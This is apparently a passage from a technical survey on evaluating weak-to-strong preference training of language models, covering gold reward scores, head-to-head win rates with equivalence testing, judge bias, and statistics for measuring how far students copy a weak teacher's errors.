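These results come from single runs. Afzali and colleagues split the test prompts into three parts and report how much the scores vary between them. For OPT-13B on HH-RLHF, the standard deviation is 4.4 points for the policy trained on human labels and 3.0 for the weighted student. If the two policies' scores are treated as separate samples, their averages of 56.9% and 60.8% differ by about 1.3 standard errors. This variation reflects the choice of test prompts but not the randomness of training, so the true uncertainty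 is larger. The 14 wins out of 16 are better evidence than any single gap. However, the comparisons aren't independent, because students in the same model family learned from teachers of the same design and a single gold model scored all the students on each dataset.

For Qwen2.5-7B, Afzali and colleagues also compare the weighted student directly with the policy trained on human labels, subtracting the policy's gold reward from the student's on each prompt. The student scores higher on more than half the prompts in each of the four datasets they test. This is better than comparing two gold reward accuracies because it doesn't involve the starting models.

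### The conflict over TL;DR summaries

TL;DR is a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries that people compared for quality. Tao and Li report that plain students beat policies trained on human labels at all four OPT sizes on this dataset. Afzali and colleagues, who say their plain students use the same method, find that the students score lower at all four sizes, averaging 50.0% against 55.2% for the policies trained on human labels.

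Both studies use OPT-125M as the teacher and OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model as the gold model. Both also train students with $\beta = 0.5$ and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, so the conflict must come from something other than these settings.

Tao and Li compare the mean scores of the finished policies, while Afzali and colleagues compare each policy with its own starting model. Both results could hold if fine-tuning on the teacher's choices gave the student a good enough starting model to finish ahead despite improving less. That seems unlikely when the teacher's choices are often wrong, though neither study reports how the starting models score on TL;DR.

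Some of Afzali and colleagues' examples show how much the starting model can affect a policy's gold reward accuracy. Asked to summarise a post about a friend's unfaithful boyfriend, one starting model wrote only "You are an assistant specialized in summarizing user-generated content", which scored −3.45. Any real summary would probably score higher, so a policy's accuracy partly measures how often its starting model fails to attempt the task. If the two starting models fail at different rates, the policies' accuracies are not comparable.

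However, the different baselines are unlikely to explain the whole conflict. The Qwen students have the same mismatch between starting models, yet they do about as well as the policies trained on human labels (58.7% against 58.1%). Afzali and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge, and the plain OPT-13B student again scored lower than the policy trained on human labels (52.8% against 55.7%).

Training length could also explain why the student fell behind. Tao and Li made one pass over the data in fine-tuning and one in DPO, while Afzali and colleagues made three in fine-tuning and five in DPO. If students copy more of the teacher's mistakes as training goes on, as they often did in Burns and colleagues' classification experiments, extra passes would hurt the student more than the policy trained on human labels. The Qwen results count against this explanation too, since those students trained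 for as many passes without falling behind. Scoring the OPT students after each pass would test the explanation directly.

Another possibility is that the teacher learned almost nothing about summaries. Random labels favour neither response, so a policy trained on them with DPO should score above its starting model about half the time. The plain OPT students averaged 50.0%. When Afzali and colleagues trained the teacher as a reward model and weighted its labels, the average rose to 58.2%, so a student can learn from a model of this size on this task. They do not report the DPO-trained teacher's accuracy on TL;DR, but on HH-RLHF it matched human preferences on only 52.1% of pairs. This explanation is incomplete, though, because plain OPT students on HH-RLHF averaged 61.2% with labels from that near-chance teacher.

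The four student sizes in Tao and Li's study also give less evidence than they seem to. If the same teacher labelled the pairs for all four students, a teacher that happened to train unusually well or badly would shift all four results in the same direction. Neither study reports training the same teacher more than once on TL;DR to see how much its labels vary.

The most likely cause seems to be a poorly trained teacher, perhaps compounded by the student's longer training, but the published figures can't confirm this. Researchers could partly test it without retraining by having the two starting models and two finished policies from each study summarize the same posts, then comparing their mean scores. If Afzali and colleagues' plain students finished ahead, the choice of measure would explain the conflict, while if they still finished behind, training would be the cause.

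### How far gold scores track human judgement

The gold model is a language model trained on preference data, and it can share preferences with the policies it scores. Tao and Li's main gold model is a version of Mistral-7B-Instruct trained on Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference data. If the collection includes the teacher's training pairs, or labels from similar crowd workers, the gold model and the teacher will make some of the same mistakes. One of the two alternative gold models is also built on Mistral-7B, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent evaluators.

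Pretraining can give reward models shared preferences even when their training data differ. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The difference persisted when the researchers trained reward models on both families with identical data and settings. They tested single words, not full responses, so the effect on a policy's mean score is unknown. Still, the result is a reason to use gold models from different families, and to avoid the teacher's and student's own families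 where possible.

Developers usually validate a gold model by checking how often it agrees with people on existing pairs of responses. This check gives little evidence about new responses from a trained policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a gold evaluator that agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. They caution that this figure does not establish that the evaluator agrees with people on stories written by trained policies.

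In their main experiment, Raychev and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate the gold evaluator and used them to label policies' stories during training. On existing stories, models that reasoned before giving a verdict matched the gold evaluator more often than models that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold evaluator gave higher ratings to policies trained with the models that answered immediately. The two kinds of model also differed in how they were trained, and a limited follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive. The experiment shows that accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can be a poor guide to how a model performs on new text, but it can't show which policies people would have preferred.

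Afzali and colleagues found a similar problem when they used the weak teacher to label responses that a 3-billion-parameter student wrote during training. The plain and weighted students reached gold reward accuracies of 56.3% and 55.1% on HH-RLHF, compared with 85.3% when a separate reward model about the teacher's size supplied the labels. Afzali and colleagues attribute the gap to a mismatch between the student's new responses and the older ones the teacher had learned from. A gold model could also be less accurate on text unlike its training data.

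Studies that compare automatic rankings of whole systems with human votes give mixed results, and most concern language models prompted to act as judges. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) cites rank correlations of about 0.95 with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous models. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports a median of 0.667 for five judges and nine systems, with one judge as low as 0.167. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues tested reward models as well as prompted judges, and found that some evaluators are consistently biased for or against particular systems and that some exaggerate the gap between strong and weak systems. Such a bias could decide a comparison between two policies that score within 0.2 points of each other, even if the evaluator ranks very different systems well.

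A closer test would have people judge policies that differ only in the preference labels used to train them. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* comes close. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO using labels from different reward models and collected 12,190 human votes on the resulting policies. Each pair of policies received about 190 votes, which gives a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. Even with this many votes, it would be hard to separate policies as close as Tao and Li's. Another limitation is that the study tested the reward models as sources of training labels, and a model that supplies good labels is not necessarily a good judge of finished policies.

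For the question of values, an average over mixed prompts can hide a change that matters. Afzali and colleagues trained Qwen teachers on different mixtures of harmlessness and helpfulness pairs, then trained 7-billion-parameter students on their labels for a balanced set:

| Teacher's training data | Harmlessness GRA, plain student | Helpfulness GRA, plain student | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% harmlessness, 20% helpfulness | 59.3 | 54.8 | 57.1 |
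| Equal shares | 57.1 | 58.9 | 58.0 |
| 20% harmlessness, 80% helpfulness | 52.2 | 62.4 | 57.3 |

The averages differ by less than one point, but the harmlessness scores differ by seven. Two of these students could get the same overall gold reward and still differ in how often they help with dangerous requests. Researchers can detect this by reporting gold scores separately for each kind of prompt, provided the gold model scores a justified refusal above a fluent harmful answer.

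## Head-to-head win rates against the human-label-trained policy

In a head-to-head comparison, a judge (a person or a large language model) reads the student's response next to that of the policy trained on human labels and picks the better one. A gold reward model instead scores each response separately. The student's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the student's response. At 50%, the judge favours neither policy overall.

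### Running the comparison

As with gold rewards, both policies answer the same held-out prompts under the same sampling settings. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), for example, uses a fixed set of 400 HH-RLHF prompts and a temperature of zero, so each policy always picks its most probable next token. Using a temperature of zero removes sampling randomness, but it tests only one of the many responses a policy could give at a higher temperature.

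The judge should see every pair twice, with the responses in swapped order, because language models often favour one position. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) measured this bias in three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model. The largest chose the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, and the smallest on 56%. When position decided the largest model's choice, it picked the first response 94% of the time. If this model judged two equally good policies and always saw the student's response first, the student would win half of the 82% of pairs where position doesn't matter and 94% of the rest, for a win rate of 58%.

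When a judge's verdict changes with the order of the two responses, researchers usually count the pair as a tie. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* excludes these pairs from the win rate. If a student wins 60 of 400 comparisons, loses 40 and ties 300, its win rate is 60% under this rule. Counting each tie as half a win gives 52.5%, and counting each tie as a full win gives 90%. Researchers should choose the rule before they see the results, and publish the numbers of wins, losses and ties.

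People should also judge a random subset of the pairs. Even if they agree with the automatic judge on most pairs, its win rate can be wrong, because the disagreements may all favour one policy. If they agree on 80% of pairs and the automatic judge picks the student in every disagreement, it overstates the student's win rate by 20 points.

### Direct comparison and comparison with the starting model

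Measures such as gold reward accuracy compare each policy with its starting model, so they don't establish which policy is better. Suppose that on every prompt, the student's response beats the starting model's, and the human-label-trained policy's response beats both. Both policies then have a 100% win rate against the starting model, but the student loses every direct comparison with the other policy.

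We also can't reliably infer the head-to-head win rate between two policies from their win rates against a third model. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude-3-Opus. If preferences were consistent, GPT-4-Turbo would also have won 68% against Claude-3-Opus, but the observed rate was different. Such discrepancies were larger between models of similar performance, and a student and a policy trained on human labels usually perform similarly.

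The starting model still belongs in the evaluation, because two policies that learned nothing from their labels would also split their comparisons evenly.

### Tao and Li's comparison on 100 prompts

Tao and Li drew 100 prompts at random from the HH-RLHF test set and had GPT-4 compare the student with the policy trained on human labels. They did this for OPT-1.3B, OPT-2.7B, OPT-6.7B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, always with OPT-125M as the teacher. They report that the student's win rate "approaches 50%" in all five cases.

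At a win rate of 50% on 100 prompts, the half-width of the 95% interval is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.098$$

or about 10 percentage points. The result is therefore compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 40% to 60%. To narrow the interval to 3 points either side, we need

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}070$$

prompts. Pooling the five students would give 500 comparisons and an interval of about 4 points, but only if the comparisons were independent, which is doubtful when all five students had the same kind of teacher.

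GPT-4 scored both responses from 1 to 10 in a single request. Tao and Li told it to ignore the order of the responses, but they do not describe repeating comparisons with the order swapped or say how they counted equal scores. If they counted only outright wins, a win rate of 50% with some ties would mean that the student won more comparisons than it lost.

The comparison helps to check the gold rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the student's 0.71-point lead on Mistral-7B corresponds to a 67% win rate. GPT-4 is unlikely to prefer the student that often, since the win rate it gives is near 50%.

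*MaPPO* (2025), which proposes a variant of DPO, reports a larger test with human judges. Five raters compared the variant with ordinary DPO on each of 1,000 prompts, and the variant won a prompt if at least three preferred it. It won 59.4% of the prompts, with an interval of ±3 points. However, the majority rule exaggerates small preferences. If each rater independently had a 55% chance of preferring the variant on every prompt, it would win 59.3% of the prompts.

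### Testing whether two policies are equivalent

In a small test, a win rate that doesn't differ significantly from 50% is weak evidence that the two policies are equally good. If a student's true win rate were 40%, a test on 100 prompts would miss the difference about half the time. Afzali and colleagues summarise Tao and Li's finding as weak labels "at times matching or surpassing" human ones, but showing that they match requires a separate test of equivalence.

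The standard method is a pair of one-sided tests, known as TOST. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains that TOST reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the two conditions differ by at least some margin unless the data rule that out. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives an equivalent rule that is easier to apply, requiring the whole 90% interval to lie inside the margin.

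Choosing the margin requires judging how large a loss would matter. One way to set it is by how much of the benefit of human labels the student could acceptably lose. In Lee and colleagues' work on helpful dialogue, the policy trained on human feedback beat its starting model 64% of the time, a lead of 0.58 in log-odds, the scale on which Bradley-Terry rewards add. A margin of 5 points would allow the student to win only 45% of the time against such a policy, which puts it behind by 0.20, or about a third of the benefit. A margin of 2 points would allow it to lose about a seventh.

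With a margin of 5 points, a true win rate between 45% and 55% counts as equivalent. If the student wins 500 of 1,000 comparisons, the 90% interval runs from 47.4% to 52.6%, and the policies pass the equivalence test. If it wins 50 of 100, the interval runs from 41.8% to 58.2%, and they fail. With a margin of 10 points, 50 wins out of 100 would pass, but 48 would fail because the interval would start at 39.8%. A researcher who chose the margin after seeing the result could therefore pick one that gave the answer they wanted.

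The number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing, if the true win rate is exactly 50%, is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 0.25}{m^2}$$

where $m$ is the margin. A 5-point margin needs about 860 prompts, and a 2-point margin about 5,400. If the true win rate is 52%, the 5-point test needs about 1,700, because the result has less room before it reaches the edge of the margin.

Ties reduce the number of prompts needed. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, the sample size for comparing two models' accuracy depends on how often they disagree on individual items. The same holds for win rates if each tie counts as half a win. When half of the comparisons are ties, the 5-point test needs only about 430 prompts. But a judge that can't tell good responses from bad ones would also produce many ties, and would make almost any two policies look equivalent. Before trusting the test,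 researchers should check that the judge can detect a known difference, such as the one between a policy trained on human labels and one trained on flipped labels.

A difference can also be statistically significant but within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found differences of up to 4.8 points between the languages for four models, but all four passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

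Like the standard errors for gold rewards, these intervals apply only to the two models compared, so drawing a conclusion about the labels still requires repeated training runs.

### Human judgements of AI-labelled training

Lee and colleagues asked people to compare policies trained on AI labels with policies trained on human labels. Their AI labeller, PaLM 2 Large, was much larger than the policies it helped to train, so it was not a weak teacher. For each source of labels, they trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning to train a policy. Three raters ranked each set of responses without ties.

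| Win rate judged by people | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

Neither head-to-head win rate differed significantly from 50%. For harmless dialogue, raters marked each response as harmless or harmful instead of choosing between two responses, because many pairs were equally safe. The policy trained on AI labels gave harmless responses 88% of the time, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model.

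The experiment most relevant to weak teachers used PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a labeller the same size as the policy. Its labels matched human labels on 62.7% of summary pairs, close to the 60.6% for Tao and Li's teacher, although Lee and colleagues' 62.7% figure covers only pairs where the human annotators were confident. The policy trained on these labels beat the starting model 68% of the time. Lee and colleagues report that this was not significantly below the 71% achieved with the larger labeller (p = 0.07).

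A 3-point gap with p = 0.07 implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. The 5-point gap between 68% and the 73% for human labels is therefore about three standard errors. This estimate is rough, because the published rates are rounded and the comparisons may differ in size. Still, it suggests that replacing people with the small labeller made the policy worse. Lee and colleagues report no direct comparison between these two policies, which would have tested this.

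*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) uses an even simpler labeller, a linear probe trained on 500 labelled pairs. The probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. It labelled up to 50,000 more pairs for training the same language model. On HH-RLHF, the probe's accuracy was between 57% and 62%, again close to that of Tao and Li's teacher.

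When Galatolo and Beloucif used DPO, the policies trained on the probe's labels clearly lost to those trained on human labels. An automatic judge compared the two policies on 500 prompts for each of five models. The policy trained on the probe's labels won 17% to 34% of comparisons and lost 61% to 67%. Human raters also preferred the policy trained on human labels in both DPO comparisons they judged.

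These results conflict with Tao and Li's win rates near 50%. Unlike Tao and Li, Galatolo and Beloucif started DPO for both policies from the same fine-tuned model, so the probe-labelled policy could not benefit from fine-tuning on the labeller's choices. This may explain only part of the conflict, because Tao and Li's two policies had similar gold rewards even without fine-tuning. Overfitting to wrong labels may explain more. Galatolo and Beloucif used twice Tao and Li's learning rate. When they applied label smoothing, which makes DPO treat each label as possibly wrong, the smallest probe-labelled policy's losses fell from 63% to 33%, though many of those losses became ties.

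With IPO, a variant of DPO intended to reduce overfitting, people preferred the probe-labelled version of Llama-3.2-3B by 76.2% to 19.0%. The automatic judge favoured the human-labelled version, giving the probe-labelled one 34.4% wins, 44.8% losses and 20.8% ties. This contradicts Galatolo and Beloucif's statement that their human and automatic results agree in direction throughout. Their main table adds wins and ties together to give 55.2%, which doesn't show that the probe-labelled version lost more often than it won.

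The result from human raters probably rests on very few comparisons. The table's caption lists 250 for each result, but no whole number of wins out of 250 rounds to 76.2%. The percentages would fit 16 wins, one tie and four losses. Still, 16 wins to 4 would be unlikely if raters had no preference, so their disagreement with the automatic judge is worth testing on a larger sample.

Another IPO result from the same paper shows why a comparison with the starting model is also needed. Gemma-3-4B trained on probe labels beat the policy trained on human labels on 21% of prompts, lost on 6%, and tied on the rest. Against the starting model, it won on 21% and lost on 68%. Galatolo and Beloucif note that one or both policies in these runs sometimes produced degenerate text, so the probe-trained policy's lead over the one trained on human labels was not a sign of successful training.

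### Judges related to the teacher

An automatic judge, like a gold model, can share the teacher's preferences and so favour the student. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage* with GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B and one of Qwen-2.5-14B on each model's answers. The three models then judged the students against one another on the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmarks.

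Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and let $A_i$ be the average of the win rates that judges $i$ and $j$ give to that student. The preference leakage score for the two models is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. For Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% between Llama and Gemini, but about zero between GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias depends on the models involved.

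The bias also depends on how closely the judge is related to the model that supplied the training data. In further tests with the GPT-4o and Gemini students, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series, and to 2.8% when they came from older ones. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' responses, so asking a judge to identify a text's source would not reveal the bias.

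The DPO result is closest to the weak teacher's case because the models supplied preference labels but did not write the responses that the student learned from. The score there was 5.2%, which in a symmetrical comparison corresponds to a win rate of 52.6% from the related judge and 47.4% from the other. This bias is much smaller than the one from fine-tuning on the judge's own text, but the shift in win rate would equal about half of a 5-point equivalence margin.

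Tao and Li's main comparison largely avoids this problem because OPT-125M and GPT-4 come from different developers, but GPT-4 would be a poor judge of the student they trained on GPT-4's labels. Human raters from the same pool as the annotators who labelled the training pairs may have the opposite bias, favouring the policy trained on those annotators' preferences.

### Equal win rates on different prompts

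An even win rate, like an average gold reward, can hide differences between types of prompt. Suppose a judge compares two policies on 1,000 prompts of four types, with no ties:

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Student's wins | Student's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday advice | 400 | 232 | 58% | 53–63% |
| Factual questions | 350 | 175 | 50% | 45–55% |
| Personal problems | 100 | 48 | 48% | 38–58% |
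| Requests for harmful help | 150 | 45 | 30% | 23–37% |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 47–53% |

The policies pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, although the student is clearly worse at handling harmful requests, because its better everyday advice makes up the difference. A random sample of 100 prompts from this set would contain about 15 harmful requests, and a win rate of 30% on those would have an interval of 23 points either side. So a test of the size Tao and Li used could easily miss the problem. Researchers who want to detect it should decide on the types of prompt in advance and include enough of each.

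Even a separate win rate for harmful requests can mislead, because the judge has to choose between two responses that may both be harmful. If both policies explain how to commit fraud, the student can win by explaining it more clearly. Rating each response on its own, as Lee and colleagues did for harmless dialogue, shows how often each policy gives harmful help.

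## Measuring how far the student agrees with its teacher

A student can write better responses than its teacher and still repeat many of the teacher's mistakes. Gold rewards and win rates can't show this copying because they measure only how good the responses are. To measure it, researchers give the student and teacher the same pairs of responses and count how often they prefer the same response in each pair.

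### Working out which response a model prefers

Researchers can read a DPO-trained model's preference from its implicit reward, as Tao and Li did to label pairs with the teacher. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, gives the calculation as a sum over the tokens of a response:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid c_i) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(t_i \mid c_i)\big]$$

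Here $t_i$ is the $i$-th token and $c_i$ is the prompt plus all the tokens before $t_i$. The formula omits the factor $\beta$, since it doesn't change which of two responses scores higher. The teacher and the student each need their own starting model as the reference. If the teacher is an ordinary reward model, as in the confidence-weighted method of Afzali and colleagues, its single score replaces the sum.

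Comparing raw probabilities would be simpler but misleading. Raw probability favours shorter responses, so two policies would agree on many pairs even if neither had learned from the other. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often a policy gives the human-preferred response a higher raw probability than the rejected one, which they call ranking accuracy. Four well-known preference-trained models with about 7 billion parameters scored 40% to 42% on one validation set, which is worse than guessing. People usually prefer longer responses, and after an adjustment for length the models scored 53% or 54%.

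### Agreement rate and kappa

The agreement rate $A$ is the share of pairs on which the student and teacher prefer the same response. The pairs should be held out from the student's training, because a DPO-trained model can memorise labels. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment in which an implicit reward model and an ordinary reward model were trained on random preference labels. On clean validation pairs, the ordinary model's loss stayed near the level of random guessing, while the implicit model's loss rose, a sign that it had fitted the random labels. A student could similarly match its teacher on the training pairs by memorising the labels, without learning any general preference.

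Some agreement would occur even if the models had nothing in common except being right fairly often. Two unrelated models that are each right on 90% of pairs will agree on 82%, since both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If the teacher's accuracy is $a_T$ and the student's is $a_S$, the agreement expected by chance is

$$A_{\text{chance}} = a_T a_S + (1-a_T)(1-a_S)$$

and the chance-corrected agreement is

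$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_{\text{chance}}}{1 - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

A value of 0 means the models agree only as often as unrelated models with the same accuracies would, and a value of 1 means they always agree.

Suppose that the teacher is right on 60.6% of pairs, as in Tao and Li's study, the student is right on 65%, and they agree on 80%. Chance agreement is $0.606 \times 0.65 + 0.394 \times 0.35 = 0.532$, so

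$$\kappa = \frac{0.800 - 0.532}{1 - 0.532} \approx 0.57$$

Kappa can't reach 1 in this example because the models have different accuracies. They could agree on at most 95.6% of pairs, which would give a kappa of 0.91.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) call this formula error consistency in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It is equivalent to Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between annotators, applied to whether each model was right. Researchers can also apply Cohen's kappa to whether each model chose the first or second response. If the order of the responses is random, each model will choose the first about half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa in the example rises to 0.60. A published kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state how they calculated chance agreement.

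Both versions treat a preference of 51% as equal to one of 99%. Goel and colleagues propose a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which uses the models' probabilities. They define it for multiple-choice questions, and a preference pair is a question with two options. Let $p_T$ and $p_S$ be the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to the human-preferred response, which for a DPO-trained model is $\sigma$ of the difference in implicit rewards. The observed agreement is the average over pairs of

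$$p_T\,p_S + (1-p_T)(1-p_S)$$

Observed agreement is the chance that the models would agree if each picked a response at random according to its probabilities. Chance agreement uses the same formula, but with each model's average probability in place of its probability on a given pair. The rest of the calculation is the same as for kappa.

Taking the probabilities into account can change the measured agreement considerably. If one model gives the first response 49% and the other gives it 51%, the agreement rate counts them as disagreeing, although their probabilities are almost identical. If one gives it 99% and the other 51%, they count as agreeing. The probabilistic agreement is close to 0.5 in both cases (0.500 and 0.510).

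However, CAPA gives low values for any two models that are unsure, even identical ones. Suppose a teacher assigns 70% probability to the human-preferred response on half the pairs and 50% on the rest. If we compare it with an exact copy, the observed agreement is 0.54 and chance agreement is 0.52, so CAPA is only 0.04. Weak teachers are often this unsure, so researchers should also report CAPA for the teacher compared with itself. A student that scores 0.03 against this teacher would be very similar to it.

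### Agreement where the teacher is wrong

Neither the agreement rate nor kappa shows whether the student copied the teacher's good judgements or its errors. To find out, researchers can calculate agreement separately for the pairs on which the teacher matches the human label and those on which it doesn't. Call these two rates $q_R$ and $q_W$. When the teacher is wrong, a student that disagrees with it must be right, because there are only two responses. The student's accuracy and overall agreement are therefore

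$$a_S = a_T\,q_R + (1-a_T)(1-q_W), \qquad A = a_T\,q_R + (1-a_T)\,q_W$$

If the student agrees with the teacher on 90% of the pairs where the teacher is right and 70% of those where it is wrong, the student's accuracy is $0.606 \times 0.9 + 0.394 \times 0.3$, or 66.4%. Its overall agreement with the teacher is $0.606 \times 0.9 + 0.394 \times 0.7$, or 82.1%. The student is almost six points more accurate than the teacher, which is right on 60.6% of pairs, even though it repeats 70% of the teacher's errors.

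The same equations allow readers to recover the split from a paper that reports only the two accuracies and the overall agreement:

$$q_W = \frac{A - a_S + (1-a_T)}{2(1-a_T)}$$

The table applies this to three students that all agree with the 60.6%-accurate teacher on 80% of pairs.

| Student's accuracy | Kappa | Agreement where teacher is right | Agreement where teacher is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
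| 55% | 0.59 | 78.9% | 81.7% |
| 65% | 0.57 | 87.1% | 69.0% |
| 75% | 0.55 | 95.4% | 56.3% |

Kappa barely changes, but the first student repeats four-fifths of the teacher's errors and the third repeats little more than half.

A student can repeat an error without learning it from the teacher. An unrelated student with 65% accuracy would match 35% of the teacher's errors by chance, and the actual figure is probably higher because models tend to get the same pairs wrong. The policy trained on human labels is a better baseline. If it matches 50% of the teacher's errors and the student matches 70%, the extra 20 points are evidence of copying, provided the gap is larger than that between two training runs on the same labels.

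The human labels also limit what this test can show. The gold model rated the teacher's choice higher on many of Tao and Li's disputed pairs, so a student that agrees with the teacher may have picked the better response. Restricting the test to pairs on which several people agree would help, but Chen and colleagues note that most preference datasets either have one rater per pair or publish only the combined label. Researchers would therefore usually have to collect new labels for a few hundred of the disputed pairs.

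Estimating the error-copying rate also requires enough pairs on which the teacher is wrong. A teacher with 60.6% accuracy is wrong on about 4,300 of 11,000 test pairs, so an error-copying rate of 70% has a standard error of 0.7 points. With 500 test pairs, the teacher is wrong on only about 200, and the standard error is 3.3 points.

### Evidence on how much students copy

In the 2023 experiments of Burns and colleagues, students agreed with their weak supervisors at a consistently high rate, often well above the supervisor's own accuracy. This means that they were copying errors. A student that copied none could agree with its supervisor only where the supervisor was right, so its agreement rate could not exceed the supervisor's accuracy. More generally,

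$$q_W \ge \frac{A - a_T}{1-a_T}$$

When the student agrees with its supervisor on 80% of examples and the supervisor is right on 60.6%, the student must repeat at least 49% of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found high agreement on all their tasks, including reward modelling, when they trained students directly on the weak labels.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, even though the larger students had more capacity to imitate and trained without early stopping. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least when fine-tuned on limited data. They point to similar findings in distillation research, where students often fail to reproduce a teacher's predictions even when they are large enough to do so.

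They could also reduce copying deliberately. They added a term to the training loss, called the confidence loss, that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions even when these contradict the weak labels. On the language tasks, agreement fell mainly on the examples that the supervisor got wrong. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few settings the student's agreement with its supervisor fell below its accuracy. Subtracting the two equations above shows what this implies when there are two possible answers:

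$$A - a_S = (1-a_T)(2q_W - 1)$$

Agreement is lower than accuracy exactly when the student repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's errors.

In reward modelling, too, students tended to copy their supervisors more as training went on, and those much larger than their supervisors often began to lose accuracy before finishing one pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points, but finding that point required correct labels. Agreement measured at the end of a long training run could therefore differ considerably from agreement measured after the first pass.

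Burns and colleagues did not study policies trained on preference labels, so it is still uncertain whether these results hold for them. More recent work on reward models gives some reason to doubt that the confidence loss would help. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion, using six preference datasets and two model families. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the confidence loss gave higher accuracy than plain training in six of twelve comparisons and lower accuracy in the other six. Accuracy doesn't show how many of the teacher's errors a student copied, so in some cases the students may have copied fewer without becoming more accurate.

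DPO-trained policies might copy their teacher more than ordinary reward models do. The random-label experiment suggests that an implicit reward can fit random labels more easily than an ordinary reward model can. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, also found that implicit rewards depend more on the particular words in a response. They trained both kinds of reward model from each of six language models on the same preference data. The implicit ones were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated test responses, but did as well or better on mathematics and code.

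A teacher and student that both respond to a stock phrase will agree on many pairs that contain it. Researchers can test for this by paraphrasing the responses and measuring agreement again. If agreement drops from 80% to 60%, much of the original agreement came from wording.

Agreement on pairs from a different dataset is informative for a similar reason. Le and colleagues found that students could do well on the dataset they learned from and gain much less on another. Plain students were on average 6.4 points below the ceiling on new datasets, but they attribute only 1.2 of those points to the weak labels, because models trained on correct labels also transferred poorly. Low accuracy on new data is therefore weak evidence that a student copied its teacher, and researchers need to check directly whether the two models make the same errors on that data.

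### Correlating scores for several responses

A pair shows only which of two responses each model prefers. If researchers collect several responses to a prompt, they can compare the models' whole rankings. Suppose there are $k$ responses and no ties, and let $D_j$ be the difference between the ranks that the two models give to response $j$. Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j D_j^2}{k(k^2-1)}$$

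Kendall's rank correlation instead counts the pairs of responses that the models put in the same order (concordant) and in opposite orders (discordant):

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant} - \text{discordant}}{k(k-1)/2}$$

Both run from −1, for exactly opposite rankings, to 1, for identical ones.

Suppose a teacher ranks five responses A, B, C, D, E. One student ranks them B, A, C, E, D, and another ranks them B, C, A, D, E. Each student reverses two of the ten pairs, so Kendall's correlation with the teacher is 0.6 for both. Spearman's correlation is 0.8 for the first student and 0.7 for the second, because the second moves response A by two places and Spearman's squares the differences in rank, which gives large moves more weight. Kendall's correlation is easier to relate to the agreement rate. With two responses per prompt, it is 1 when the models agree and −1 when they disagree, so its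 average over prompts is twice the agreement rate minus 1, or 0.6 for an agreement rate of 80%.

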